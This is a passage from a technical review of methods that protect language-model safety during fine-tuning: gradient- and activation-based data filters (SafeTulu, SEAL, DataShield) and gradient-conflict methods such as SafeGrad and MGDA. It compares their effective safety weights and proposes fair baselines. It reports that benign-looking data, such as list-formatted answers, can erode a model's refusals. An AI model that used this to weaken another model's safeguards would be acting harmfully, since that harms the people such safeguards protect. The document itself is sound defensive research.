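| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 33.0 / 65.3 | 25.2 / 70.9 | 22.1 / 49.5 | 50.9 / 68.6 |
| Random removal | 36.5 / 69.7 | 25.3 / 61.6 | 21.5 / 47.7 | 51.2 / 63.8 |
| AI judge | 37.3 / 69.2 | 25.8 / 70.0 | 22.4 / 57.3 | 50.4 / 73.5 |
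| Two-sided gradient score | 37.0 / 63.6 | 23.5 / 55.7 | 22.2 / 47.6 | 50.9 / 71.7 |
| SafeTulu | 37.8 / 65.1 | 25.3 / 67.1 | 22.2 / 51.1 | 51.3 / 66.5 |

Filtering did not clearly reduce capability. Qwen's apparent gain of almost five points probably isn't real, since removing random examples produced most of it and the runs on the full dataset varied widely. The small models scored close to chance on some tests, such as the medical exam MedQA, so those tests couldn't have detected much damage. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are more reassuring because it had more ability to lose. SafeTulu's models refused harmless requests about as often as those trained on the full dataset, so they didn't become safer by refusing everything.

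Reddy and colleagues show that SafeTulu is a safer dataset to train on than Tulu 3. But they don't report attack success rates from before the Tulu 3 training, so we can't tell whether that training made these models less safe or, if it did, how much of the loss SafeTulu prevents.

#### Was the AI judge a fair comparison?

For Llama-3.2-1B, Reddy and colleagues also varied how much data they removed, which is much like varying a safety weight. The table gives attack success rates for GCG.

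| Share removed | AI judge | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

The main experiments removed 20% of the training data, which was the best setting for gradient screening but a bad one for the judge. With each method at its best setting, the gap between them on this model shrinks from nearly nine points to under five. When both remove 10%, their results are too close to tell apart.

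The judge probably did badly at 20% because it chose most of the examples it removed at random. It removed almost the same share, between 15.4% and 15.7%, of many unrelated subsets covering maths, code and science. It probably gave nearly all of these examples a score of 0, and it broke ties at random. In that case, it flagged only about 5% of the dataset as unsafe to any degree, and roughly three quarters of the examples it removed were a random sample of the rest. Reddy and colleagues instead take the similar shares as a sign that the judge responds only to the surface of the text. The comparison still favours gradients, because the gradient score could rank examples after the judge had none left to flag.

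#### A one-sided score that worked

SafeTulu's score compares examples only with unsafe answers. That design failed for He and colleagues, yet SafeTulu's score beat their two-sided one. Reddy and colleagues use whole answers instead of the first ten tokens, and thousands of unsafe answers grouped into clusters instead of one average of ten. Any of these changes could explain the difference, but Reddy and colleagues don't test them separately. The older method may also have been at a disadvantage, because their version of it averages over SafeRLHF's whole range of harmful prompts, and He and colleagues suspected that prompts from a single category give a cleaner signal.

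The one-sided score is visibly flawed, since it removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets that Tulu 3 includes for safety training. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal of a request for help with illegal pornography. A refusal and a harmful answer to similar prompts share much of their vocabulary and subject matter, so their gradients can be similar even though they train the model toward opposite behaviors. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers is meant to correct this. A two-sided version of SimpleLoRIF might keep more of the refusals and would be easy to test.

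### SEAL and the two DataShields

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn which examples to keep instead of scoring each one separately. Their method gives every example a weight $\sigma_i$ and looks for the weights that produce the safest model after training:

$$\min_{\sigma}\; L_S(\theta^*(\sigma)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\sigma) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \sigma_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

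Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $L_S$ is the loss on a set of safe answers. If training were a single gradient step, raising $\sigma_i$ would change the safety loss by $-\eta\, g_S \cdot g_i$ per unit. SEAL extends this inner-product influence score to a whole training run. It trains one model on both the safe answers and the weighted data, and compares it with another trained on the weighted data alone. If the first model fits an example worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with safety, and SEAL lowers its weight. The experiments mostly used a version that needs less compute because it omits the second model.

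SEAL did well when the data contained openly unsafe examples. Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and used SEAL to select the best 80%. In 69.3% of comparisons on harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama-3-8B-Instruct model to one trained on all the data. The figure was 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80%. When the data was purely benign, SEAL had no advantage over random selection on the harmful prompts (52.6% against 53.5%), though it did slightly better on a second test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

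Two unrelated methods from 2026 are both called DataShield, and neither uses gradients. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from an observation about activations. After benign fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently, but its activations had moved in the direction that separates complying from refusing. They call this the compliance direction, $v$. It is the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on refusals, taken from the layer that separates the two best. An example's score is

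$$(h(y') - h(y)) \cdot v,$$

where $h(y')$ is the average activation on the training answer and $h(y)$ is the one on the answer the model would have given anyway. To save time, they replace the second term with the activation at the end of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly and removed the riskiest 20%. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI. The last column is the time needed to score the Alpaca examples with Llama-3-8B.

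| Filter | Alpaca, DirectHarm4 | Alpaca, HEx-PHI | Dolly, DirectHarm4 | Dolly, HEx-PHI | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 34.5 | 80.5 | 59.7 | – |
| Two-sided gradient score | 52.0 | 27.9 | 71.5 | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| SEAL | 42.5 | 16.6 | 53.8 | 29.7 | 40 |
| DataShield | 32.5 | 10.3 | 47.0 | 17.9 | 0.5 |

The original model had rates of 11.0% and 7.9%, so even the best filter left a lot of damage, particularly on Dolly. Some of the paper's results for the other two models repeat each other exactly, which looks like a copying error and is a reason to rely on the Llama-3.1 figures. The comparison also lacks a baseline that removes examples at random.

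The other *DataShield*, by Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), scores each example with three models and averages the results. For each model, it finds 16 main directions in the activations on unsafe answers and 16 in the activations on safe ones. Each set of directions spans a subspace. An example's risk is the share of its activation's squared length that lies in the unsafe subspace, minus the share in the safe subspace. Using several directions seems to help. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate after filtering was 7.6% with the subspace score, compared with 19.3% with a score based on one average safe direction and one average unsafe direction.

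Wu and colleagues did include a random control. They filtered Alpaca and fine-tuned four models that weren't used in the scoring. The average attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 40.6% without filtering and 38.1% after removing a random 20%. It was 25.6% with the two-sided gradient score, 25.5% with SEAL and 13.4% with DataShield. A second version worked about as well; it keeps every example but masks the riskiest parts of the answers so that the model doesn't learn from them.

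Both DataShields outperform the older gradient score with a fraction of the compute, which challenges the idea that gradients are especially informative because they describe how an example would change the model. Nobody has compared either of them with SimpleLoRIF, though. The older score's results also vary a great deal between papers, although the newly proposed method performed best in each. The older score was clearly useful in Wu and colleagues' experiments, modestly useful in Zhang and colleagues', and close to useless on some of Reddy and colleagues' models.

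### What the filters remove

Many of the highest-scoring examples in He and colleagues' results were lists or mathematics. When they built the score from prompts about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list. With prompts about hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions. These categories were risky even when the examples were chosen at random. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds.

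In SafeTulu, the pattern is less clear. Reddy and colleagues removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of maths problems whose solutions often run Python code, but 19.4% of a set based on GSM8K. Within NuminaMath, error messages from failed code were 1.7 times as common in the removed examples as in the rest. In the sets of simpler problems, the filter removed arithmetic word problems more often than problems that required algebra. It also removed many short requests to write a Python function.

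Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but some of their results don't fit this explanation. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples, the filter removed more of the general discussions of software design and kept more of the answers with working code. They found these patterns by comparing thousands of words and phrases, and describe them as suggestive rather than established.

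In WildChat, a set of real conversations, the filter removed English examples 1.5 times as often as average. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's multilingual data may be unusually clean, but the pattern probably has nothing to do with safety. The unsafe answers they compared everything with are in English, and two English texts tend to have similar gradients regardless of their content.

The methods also differ in the length of the examples they flag. Zhang and colleagues' riskiest examples had much longer answers than their safest ones, and were more often brainstorming and open questions than classification or reading comprehension. SafeTulu's removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the eleven largest subsets. The two methods probably aren't finding the same property of the data, so a developer shouldn't treat either one's list of risky categories as a general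 rule.

### Do scores carry over to other models?

Examples that score highest on one model often weaken safety in other models too, but less than in the original. He et al. took the 100 Alpaca examples that scored highest on Llama-2-7B-Chat and used them to fine-tune three other models. The attack success rate was 33 points higher than with random examples on Llama-2-13B-Chat, 17 points higher on Llama-3-8B and 15 points higher on Gemma-7B. On the original model, the gap was more than 53 points.

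SafeTulu is the strongest evidence of transfer, since a dataset built with the gradients of one 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer for Llama and Olmo models and for a model 13 times as large. Shen and colleagues also trained SEAL's selector on smaller models and then used it for Merlinite-7B. When they kept 80% of the data, SEAL raised safety by 16 to 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 5 points for random selection. Random selection did as well as SEAL when they kept only 20%, presumably because training on so little data did less damage.

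Transfer is plausible when the score picks up something about the text itself, such as its format, but less plausible for subtler effects. In the insecure-code experiment, Reddy and colleagues swapped the two models' harmful answers. The fine-tuned Mistral model still separated insecure from secure programs using Qwen's answers, with an AUC of 0.832. But the fine-tuned Qwen model using Mistral's answers had an AUC of 0.247, so secure programs usually scored as more dangerous than insecure ones.

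Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it's worth computing a gradient score on the model the developer plans to train. After they filtered Dolly with the two-sided score, the average attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 19.8% when they computed the score on the target model and 26.3% when they didn't. But with their own method, which never uses the target model, the rate was 10.6%.

### Similarity and cause

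A high score means that an example's gradient points in a similar direction to those of harmful answers, but training on the example may not make the model less safe. The SafeTulu results are more direct evidence of an effect on safety because they compare models trained with and without the high-scoring data, but they cover about 188,000 examples at once. A small part of that group could cause the whole effect, and much of the rest could be harmless or even improve safety.

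Removing those examples also changed the mixture of subjects in the dataset. SafeTulu has relatively more advanced maths and less of several general instruction sets than Tulu 3. Random removal leaves the mixture unchanged, so it doesn't control for this. A better control would remove as many examples from each subset as were removed to make SafeTulu, but choose them at random. If that dataset were as safe as SafeTulu, the individual scores would have been useful only for identifying the riskier subsets.

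He and colleagues found that random Alpaca examples had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04 with the harmful gradients, varying by only 0.003 between samples. The similarity was 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K problems. These differences are far too large to be noise. But random GSM8K problems did about as much damage as random lists, despite their much lower similarity, so the size of the similarity is a poor guide to how much harm the data does.

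Removing the most similar examples doesn't make the rest safe either. Guo and colleagues' 100 least similar Alpaca examples still pushed the attack success rate above 50%. They conclude that gradient conflict is sufficient but not necessary to break safety. He and colleagues' lowest-scoring Alpaca examples gave a rate of only 3.8%, also with batches of 20, so the result depends on the model, its previous safety training or how the researchers rank and test examples. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusing was still present inside the fine-tuned model, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it. If nearly any helpful answer slightly strengthens the signal for complying, a filter can slow the loss of safety but can't stop it.

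The same data can be dangerous in one training run and fairly safe in another, depending on how the model is trained. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 highest-scoring GSM8K problems, batches of 10 or 20 did much more damage than batches of 50. An influence score is based on one training step on one example, whereas larger batches average many examples together and take fewer steps.

The best evidence of cause comes from an experiment without similarity scores, in which He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as numbered or bulleted lists. The attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the questions were the same and the answers' content had barely changed. The format itself must have caused most of the increase, perhaps because a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with an apology. Rewriting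 risky lists as ordinary prose might therefore be an alternative to filtering that keeps their information, but He and colleagues didn't try it. Researchers could test the other patterns in a similar way, by removing only the failed Python runs from NuminaMath, or only the arithmetic stories, and checking whether the model becomes safer.

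## Whether conflict resolution controls the tradeoff or moves the choice of weights

With fixed weighting, a developer chooses the weight of the safety loss in advance. Methods that resolve gradient conflicts instead calculate each update from the gradients. With one task loss and one safety loss, most of these updates are still weighted sums of the two gradients, but the algorithm sets the safety weight and the developer often never sees it.

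### The safety weight behind a projection

When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad steps against the projected task gradient plus $\rho$ times the safety gradient. Collecting the terms that contain $g_S$ gives

$$g_T' + \rho g_S = g_T + \rho_{\text{eff}}\, g_S, \qquad \rho_{\text{eff}} = \rho - \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}.$$

This is the update that fixed weighting would make with a safety weight of $\rho_{\text{eff}}$. The inner product is negative, so the effective weight is higher than $\rho$. In the running example, with a task gradient of (3, 1), a safety gradient of (−1, 2) and $\rho = 1$, the effective weight is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. If the task gradient is (30, 10) instead, the effective weight is 3.

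The added term is the smallest safety weight at which a small step doesn't raise the safety loss. In the example, this weight is 0.2. SafeGrad in effect calculates this weight at every step and adds $\rho$ to it as a margin.

The weight implied by other methods follows in the same way. The table includes the range of weights that would lower both losses.

| Method | Safety weight, task gradient (3, 1) | Safety weight, task gradient (30, 10) |
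|---|---|---|
| Any weight that lowers both losses | 0.2 to 10 | 2 to 100 |
| RACO, asked for 0.25, with $c = 0.4$ | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| Projecting only the safety gradient | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| PCGrad | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| SafeGrad, $\rho = 1$ | 1.2 | 3 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 1.4 | 14 |
| MGDA | 1.8 | 67 |
| OGPSA, with the task as its only reference | 10 | 100 |

PCGrad and GAPO with $p = 2$ have the same weights because, for two conflicting gradients, they always step in the same direction. PCGrad finds that direction by projection and GAPO by searching for the shortest vector. GAPO with $p = 1$ always uses the ratio of the gradients' lengths, which is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. In the first example, this ratio is $\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{5} = \sqrt{2}$. MGDA's 1.8 is 11/6, rounded. OGPSA's weight is always at the top of the range, where the task loss stops falling.

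*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* bounds how far PCGrad can move these weights. The extra weight on a gradient can't exceed the ratio of the other gradient's length to its own. PCGrad can therefore add a lot of weight to a safety gradient that is much shorter than the task gradient, but very little to the task gradient.

SafeGrad's distribution-matching loss makes the safety gradient very short early in training. In the earlier one-weight model, with task gradient $g$, curvature $f$ and distance moved $\delta$, the effective weight is $\rho + |g|/(f|\delta|)$. After one step with a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 1, the second term is 1,000, so raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 increases the effective weight by only 10%. This may partly explain why the same change in $\rho$ had so little effect in Yi and colleagues' experiments, although they didn't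 record the gradients' lengths.

The equivalence has limits. A method that projects each layer separately gives each layer its own safety weight, and no single weighted loss would produce that update. OGPSA with several reference datasets gives each dataset a weight, which can be negative when the safety and reference gradients agree. NSPO and GuardSpace use activations to restrict updates, so their updates aren't weighted sums of these two gradients. AdamW also rescales the update it receives, but it does the same to the gradient of a fixed weighted sum.

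### Preferences hidden in technical settings

A developer who no longer sets a safety weight still makes other choices that affect the balance between safety and capability. Researchers changed one such choice in several of the earlier experiments.

| Choice | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which gradient to project | NeuronGuard, one chosen at random → both | Task accuracy 92% → 66%, with more successful attacks |
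| Safety loss | SafeGrad, refusals → distribution matching | Harmful score 11.7 → 4.4 |
| Reference data | OGPSA, helpfulness → truthfulness | SimpleQA 1.9 → 3.2, HHH 88.7 → 87.5 |
| Size of the subspace | OrthAlign, 12 → 26 directions | Harmless answers 93.8% → 81.3% |
| Refresh interval | OGPSA, every 5 steps → every 2 | StrongReject 72.6 → 80.6, IFEval 63.4 → 59.9 |
| Normalisation | GAPO, $p = 1$ → $p = 2$ | Harmlessness 7.9 → 6.8, helpfulness 7.5 → 7.7 |
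| Share of data removed | SafeTulu's gradient score, 20% → 40% | Attack success rate 30.3% → 39.0% |

Some of these settings work better than others. But changing the refresh interval or the normalisation exponent trades one objective for another, as changing a safety weight does. The correction size $c$ in RACO is similar. Chen and colleagues kept the developer's weights fixed and varied $c$ from 0.35 to 0.45, and larger values gave slightly better but longer summaries. Two developers who both ask for a weight of 0.8 on quality can therefore get different trade-offs if they use different values of $c$.

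The scale of the loss also matters. Doubling the safety loss doubles its influence under fixed weighting, but can reduce it under MGDA, which gives longer gradients less weight. In the running example, doubling the loss lowers the implied safety weight, measured in the original units, from 1.8 to 1.1. Even summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it could therefore change the result.

Batch size has a similar effect on SafeGrad. Noise from small batches makes the safety gradient longer without changing its average inner product with the task gradient. If the noise has three times the squared length of the true gradient, SafeGrad adds about a quarter of the break-even weight it would add without noise. SafeGrad also adds safety weight only when the inner product is negative, so when noise makes the sign vary between steps, it adds weight on some steps and never subtracts any on the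 others.

A fixed weight isn't completely transparent either, because a safety weight of 1 means little until the developer also specifies the loss, the data and the optimiser. But the developer can vary this one number while keeping everything else the same, which makes its effect easy to measure.

### The same two losses, five different endpoints

Even with exact gradients and unlimited training, these methods can end at different parameter values. For example, in a model with two parameters, the task loss could be half the squared distance from (0, 0) and the safety loss half the squared distance from (1, 0). Every point on the line segment between those two minima is Pareto optimal, because moving closer to one minimum means moving away from the other.

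Suppose training starts at (0.36, 0.48) and takes very small steps. The table shows where each method ends and which fixed safety weight would have led to the same point.

| Method | Endpoint | Equivalent fixed safety weight |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.36, 0) | 0.56 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.40, 0) | 0.67 |
| Fixed weighting, $\rho = 1$ | (0.50, 0) | 1 |
| OGPSA, with the task as its only reference | (0.60, 0) | 1.5 |
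| SafeGrad, any positive $\rho$ | (1, 0) | none is large enough |

Fixed weighting would reach (0.50, 0) from any starting point. MGDA moves straight to the nearest point on the line, so the starting point determines the trade-off. From (0.9, 1) it would end at (0.9, 0), which corresponds to a safety weight of 9. OGPSA minimises the safety loss while keeping the task loss at its starting level, so its endpoint also depends on the original model.

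Each SafeGrad step lowers the safety loss by at least $\eta\rho\|g_S\|^2$ to first order, so the updates can't stop at a compromise where the safety gradient is still non-zero. The effective weight on safety rises as the model approaches the safety minimum, from 2 at (0.5, 0) to 10 at (0.9, 0) and 100 at (0.99, 0). Yi and colleagues describe $\rho$ as balancing the task against safety, but in this idealised setting safety effectively takes strict priority, and $\rho$ controls how fast the model reaches the minimum, not where it stops.

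Giving safety strict priority needn't reduce task performance much in a large network. With 100 safety examples and millions of trainable weights, many different settings of the weights should give nearly the same safety loss, and SafeGrad can improve the task while moving among them. This is consistent with SafeGrad's small loss of accuracy on SST2. Because the priority is strict, SafeGrad offers little help to a developer who would accept slightly worse safety for much better performance, or who has a large and varied safety dataset that leaves less room to improve the task.

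P-GAPO has a related problem, although it is meant to let developers state their preferences. It multiplies unit-length gradients by the developer's weights and adds them. Two unit vectors multiplied by 0.8 and 0.2 can never cancel, so the method can't stop at a compromise between the objectives. In the example, a weight of 0.8 on the task would take the model to (0, 0). Li and colleagues got a spread of results with different weights, but that spread probably depends on training length and gradient noise.

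Researchers working on these methods recognise part of the problem. Chen and colleagues criticise MGDA because it may converge to arbitrary Pareto-critical points that don't reflect what the user wants. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that two versions of MGDA favoured different objectives on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and concluded that "these trade-offs are inherent to the algorithms". They present their method partly as a way to treat objectives fairly, since fixed weights can neglect the ones that are harder to learn. But favouring objectives that are far from their minimum is also a judgement about what is fair, and the people affected by the model may not share it.

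### Arguments that the control is real

The best argument for adaptive weights is that the developer often doesn't know what the training data contains. A provider that fine-tunes thousands of models on customers' data can't tune the safety weight for each one. In the running example, a weight of 1 is safe with the shorter task gradient and harmful with the longer one, while SafeGrad lowers the safety loss in both cases without any adjustment.

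Adjusting the weight at each step isn't always more efficient than keeping it fixed, however. Suppose training consists of two steps with the same safety gradient, the first with a task gradient of (3, 1) and the second with (30, 10). SafeGrad uses weights of 1.2 and 3. In multiples of the learning rate, it lowers the safety loss by 5 on each step and the task loss by 978.8 in total. A fixed weight of 2.1 lowers the safety loss by the same total of 10 and the task loss by 986.9. SafeGrad does slightly worse because it puts more weight on safety in the second step, where each unit of that weight reduces task progress more.

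With the fixed weight, safety loss falls by 9.5 on the first step and 0.5 on the second. An even reduction is valuable if damage to safety is hard to reverse, or if curvature makes the damage grow. But Guo and colleagues restored refusals with as few as ten examples, so it isn't obvious that every step needs protection.

#### Priorities as constraints

A developer may not want to exchange safety for capability at any fixed rate. "Be as useful as possible without becoming less safe" is a constraint, and projection expresses it fairly directly. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's update is the closest vector to the task gradient that satisfies

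$$u \cdot g_S \ge \rho\,\|g_S\|^2.$$

To first order, this requires the safety loss to fall at least $\rho$ times as fast as it would in training on safety alone. The effective weight is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, which is the rate at which task progress falls as the constraint tightens.

Safe RLHF constrains the level of harm instead of the change at each step, and adjusts a multiplier during training to keep the cost model's score at or below zero. At the solution, the multiplier acts as a fixed safety weight, but the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and doesn't need to know the weight in advance. Many people find this more natural than choosing a weight. Li and colleagues note that training the multiplier alongside the model makes the method more complex and less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

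These constraints limit a measured quantity, such as the loss on 100 refusals or a cost model's score, so they are useful only to the extent that this quantity tracks the harm a released model will do. The developer also has to choose the limit, and one that the starting model already nearly meets will have little effect.

#### Trade-offs that fixed weights can't reach

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights miss some of the best trade-offs altogether. Suppose a developer can choose between three models:

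| Model | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are Pareto optimal. C has a lower weighted sum than A only if the safety weight is above 1.5, and a lower one than B only if the weight is below about 0.67, so no weight selects C. Constraining the safety loss to at most 0.6 would select it.

Minimising a weighted sum of two losses amounts to moving a straight line across a plot of them until it touches the set of achievable models. The line can't touch a point where the edge of that set dents inward. Lu and colleagues say such dents are a serious concern when training language models with reinforcement learning, because rewards depend so non-linearly on a model's parameters.

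A non-linear relationship can still produce a front with no dents. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. If the losses measure average reward, a model that gave A's answers half the time and B's answers half the time would have an average loss of 0.5 on each objective and would beat C on both. If the network can represent such mixtures, the front has no dents. Real networks have limits and training may not find the mixture, so dents remain possible, but researchers need to demonstrate them. A developer may also reject a model that complies with harmful requests half the time, whatever its average score.

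Even if the Pareto front has a dent, only some of the methods could reach a point in it. MGDA can stop there because it stops at any Pareto-critical point, but whether it gets there depends on the model's initial weights. RACO converges only to critical points of the developer's weighted loss, and SafeGrad moves toward the minimum of the safety loss.

### Results with well-tuned fixed weights

Multi-task learning researchers debated this question before language model researchers did. In 2022, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* compared several conflict-resolution methods with a plain sum of the losses on image classification, street-scene analysis and simulated robot control. None consistently beat the plain sum when it was trained with ordinary regularisation, such as penalties on large weights. On a problem with 40 tasks, PCGrad was about 35 times slower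 than the plain sum. The paper suggests that these methods work partly by preventing overfitting. PCGrad, for example, stops wherever two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the sum of the losses could still fall.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this more directly by tracing a full trade-off curve. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. With French and Chinese, the results of MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all fell on the same trade-off curve as those of fixed weighting. In most runs, the weights implied by the adaptive methods barely changed during training.

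For French and Romanian, a low-resource pair, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages. The adaptive methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues spent similar compute on a model four times as deep, which did better on both languages.

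According to Li and colleagues, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, a 2023 theoretical study by Hu and colleagues, argued that fixed weighting has inherent difficulty reaching balanced trade-offs. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that limitation but says that fixed weighting has matched or outperformed more complex methods in many large experiments. It identifies the main remaining problem as the amount of training needed to find good weights, since a search usually requires several runs, and proposes a way to find them in one.

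These results set a sensible starting expectation, but translation differs from fine-tuning on customers' data, where someone may deliberately add examples to make the model less safe. A fixed weight can replace an adaptive weight that barely changes during a run. With SafeGrad, the effective weight might change by several orders of magnitude, so a constant might not be an adequate substitute.

### How safety papers tune their baselines

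To show that a method does more than select a different weight, researchers need to compare it with fixed weighting at many weights. Only some of the papers do this.

| Method | Fixed-weight baseline | Settings tried for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | SafeInstr at one mixing ratio | Six values of $\rho$ |
| RACO | Weighted DPO at five weights | The same five weights, with $c$ tuned for each model family |
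| P-GAPO | Weighted rewards at four weights | The same four weights |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Equal weights only | No preference weights |
| Dynamic reward weighting | Three preset weightings | Weights that adapt during training |

The comparison between SafeGrad and SafeInstr is the least informative about the effect of projection, because SafeInstr uses a different safety loss and a much smaller safety weight. Yi and colleagues also don't report results from several random seeds.

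The dynamic weighting experiments have a similar gap. Lu and colleagues' three baselines give conciseness weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.375, but their method quickly lowered that weight to about 0.2, below all three. A fixed weight of 0.2 would be the obvious control. It might produce the same short, accurate answers, or it might fail because the model needs to learn conciseness early and accuracy later.

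Vári-Kakas and colleagues chose equal weights as a neutral baseline, reasoning that their four objectives come from the same prompts and none has priority. That is reasonable for comparing default settings. But in the French and Romanian experiment, unequal fixed weights improved results for both languages. If they also improved all four objectives here, MGDA-Decoupled's small advantage could disappear.

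RACO has the strongest evidence. Chen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves, and RACO's curve was the outermost for summary quality and conciseness on both models. Choosing a different weight on the same curve couldn't produce that result. However, RACO had one more setting to tune than the baseline, and the summarisation curves appear to use the same held-out examples that they used to compare values of $c$. This gives RACO a small advantage that a separate test set would remove.

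Comparing RACO and the baseline at the same requested weight would be misleading, because RACO changes that weight, from 0.25 to 0.81 in the running example. The correction gives more weight to whichever objective would improve least, which tends to move extreme weights towards the middle. This may be why RACO's models were slightly less harmless and much more helpful than the baselines when the developer strongly favoured harmlessness.

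P-GAPO's results are less consistent, since its advantage over fixed weights disappeared when the developer strongly favoured one objective. Li and colleagues' main comparison for GAPO omits a fixed, equally weighted sum of the two rewards, although one version of the algorithm may reduce to that sum.

Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard with and without projection, a rare direct comparison, but the version without projection, a plain sum, used only one weighting. OGPSA's mixed results raise a similar question because its main data-mixing baseline used one fixed amount of general data, and a different amount might have given better safety or better general ability.

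### What a fair comparison would involve

A fair test would use the same safety loss for every method. For SafeGrad, this means training with the distribution-matching loss both with and without projection. The test would also vary the fixed safety weight across several powers of ten, because SafeGrad's effective weight may be far above the usual range. Each method would then have a curve of harmful scores against task accuracy instead of a single point.

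The effective-weight identity makes a more revealing experiment possible. Researchers could record $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ at every step of a SafeGrad run, which requires only two inner products, and then train three more models:

1. One uses the median recorded weight throughout training. An average would give too much influence to a few steps with tiny safety gradients.
2. One follows a smoothed version of the recorded weights, but sees the training examples in a different order.
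3. One uses SafeGrad itself with that second order.

If the constant weight does as well as SafeGrad, the method's main contribution is finding a good weight. If only the smoothed schedule does as well, the timing matters but the response to individual batches doesn't. SafeGrad would need to beat both to show that resolving conflicts step by step has a benefit of its own. The researchers should project the update that AdamW actually applies, or at least measure how much conflict returns after rescaling.

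It is hard to tune methods equally. Xin and colleagues examined the common practice of trying only three learning rates, each ten times the last. They found that the arbitrary choice of where to start that grid caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Running several seeds is still necessary, but it can't correct for a badly tuned baseline. Each method should therefore get the same number of tuning runs over closely spaced learning rates, and the final scores should come from data not used for tuning.

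The methods should also be compared with equal compute. In Yi and colleagues' measurements, one SafeGrad run used almost four times the GPU memory and time of ordinary fine-tuning. Fixed weighting would also use more compute than ordinary training, because it needs safety data and, with the distribution-matching loss, the original model's predictions. Any compute it saves relative to SafeGrad should go towards searching for a better weight. For methods such as OGPSA, the total should include the compute used to choose the reference data and refresh interval.

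The harmful test prompts should come from different sources than the safety examples and should include disguised requests. The evaluation should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because a high safety weight could improve the score on harmful prompts by making the model refuse too much. General capability tests would reveal any damage outside the customer's task.

Finally, the comparison should reflect that a provider doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful. Researchers could choose every setting using data with one proportion of harmful examples, then keep those settings for datasets ranging from entirely benign to mostly harmful. A fixed weight tuned separately for each proportion might match SafeGrad, but a provider couldn't use it without knowing the proportion in each customer's data. If one setting of SafeGrad did well across the whole range and no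 single fixed weight did, adaptive weighting would have a practical advantage even if it never reached a better trade-off on any one dataset.
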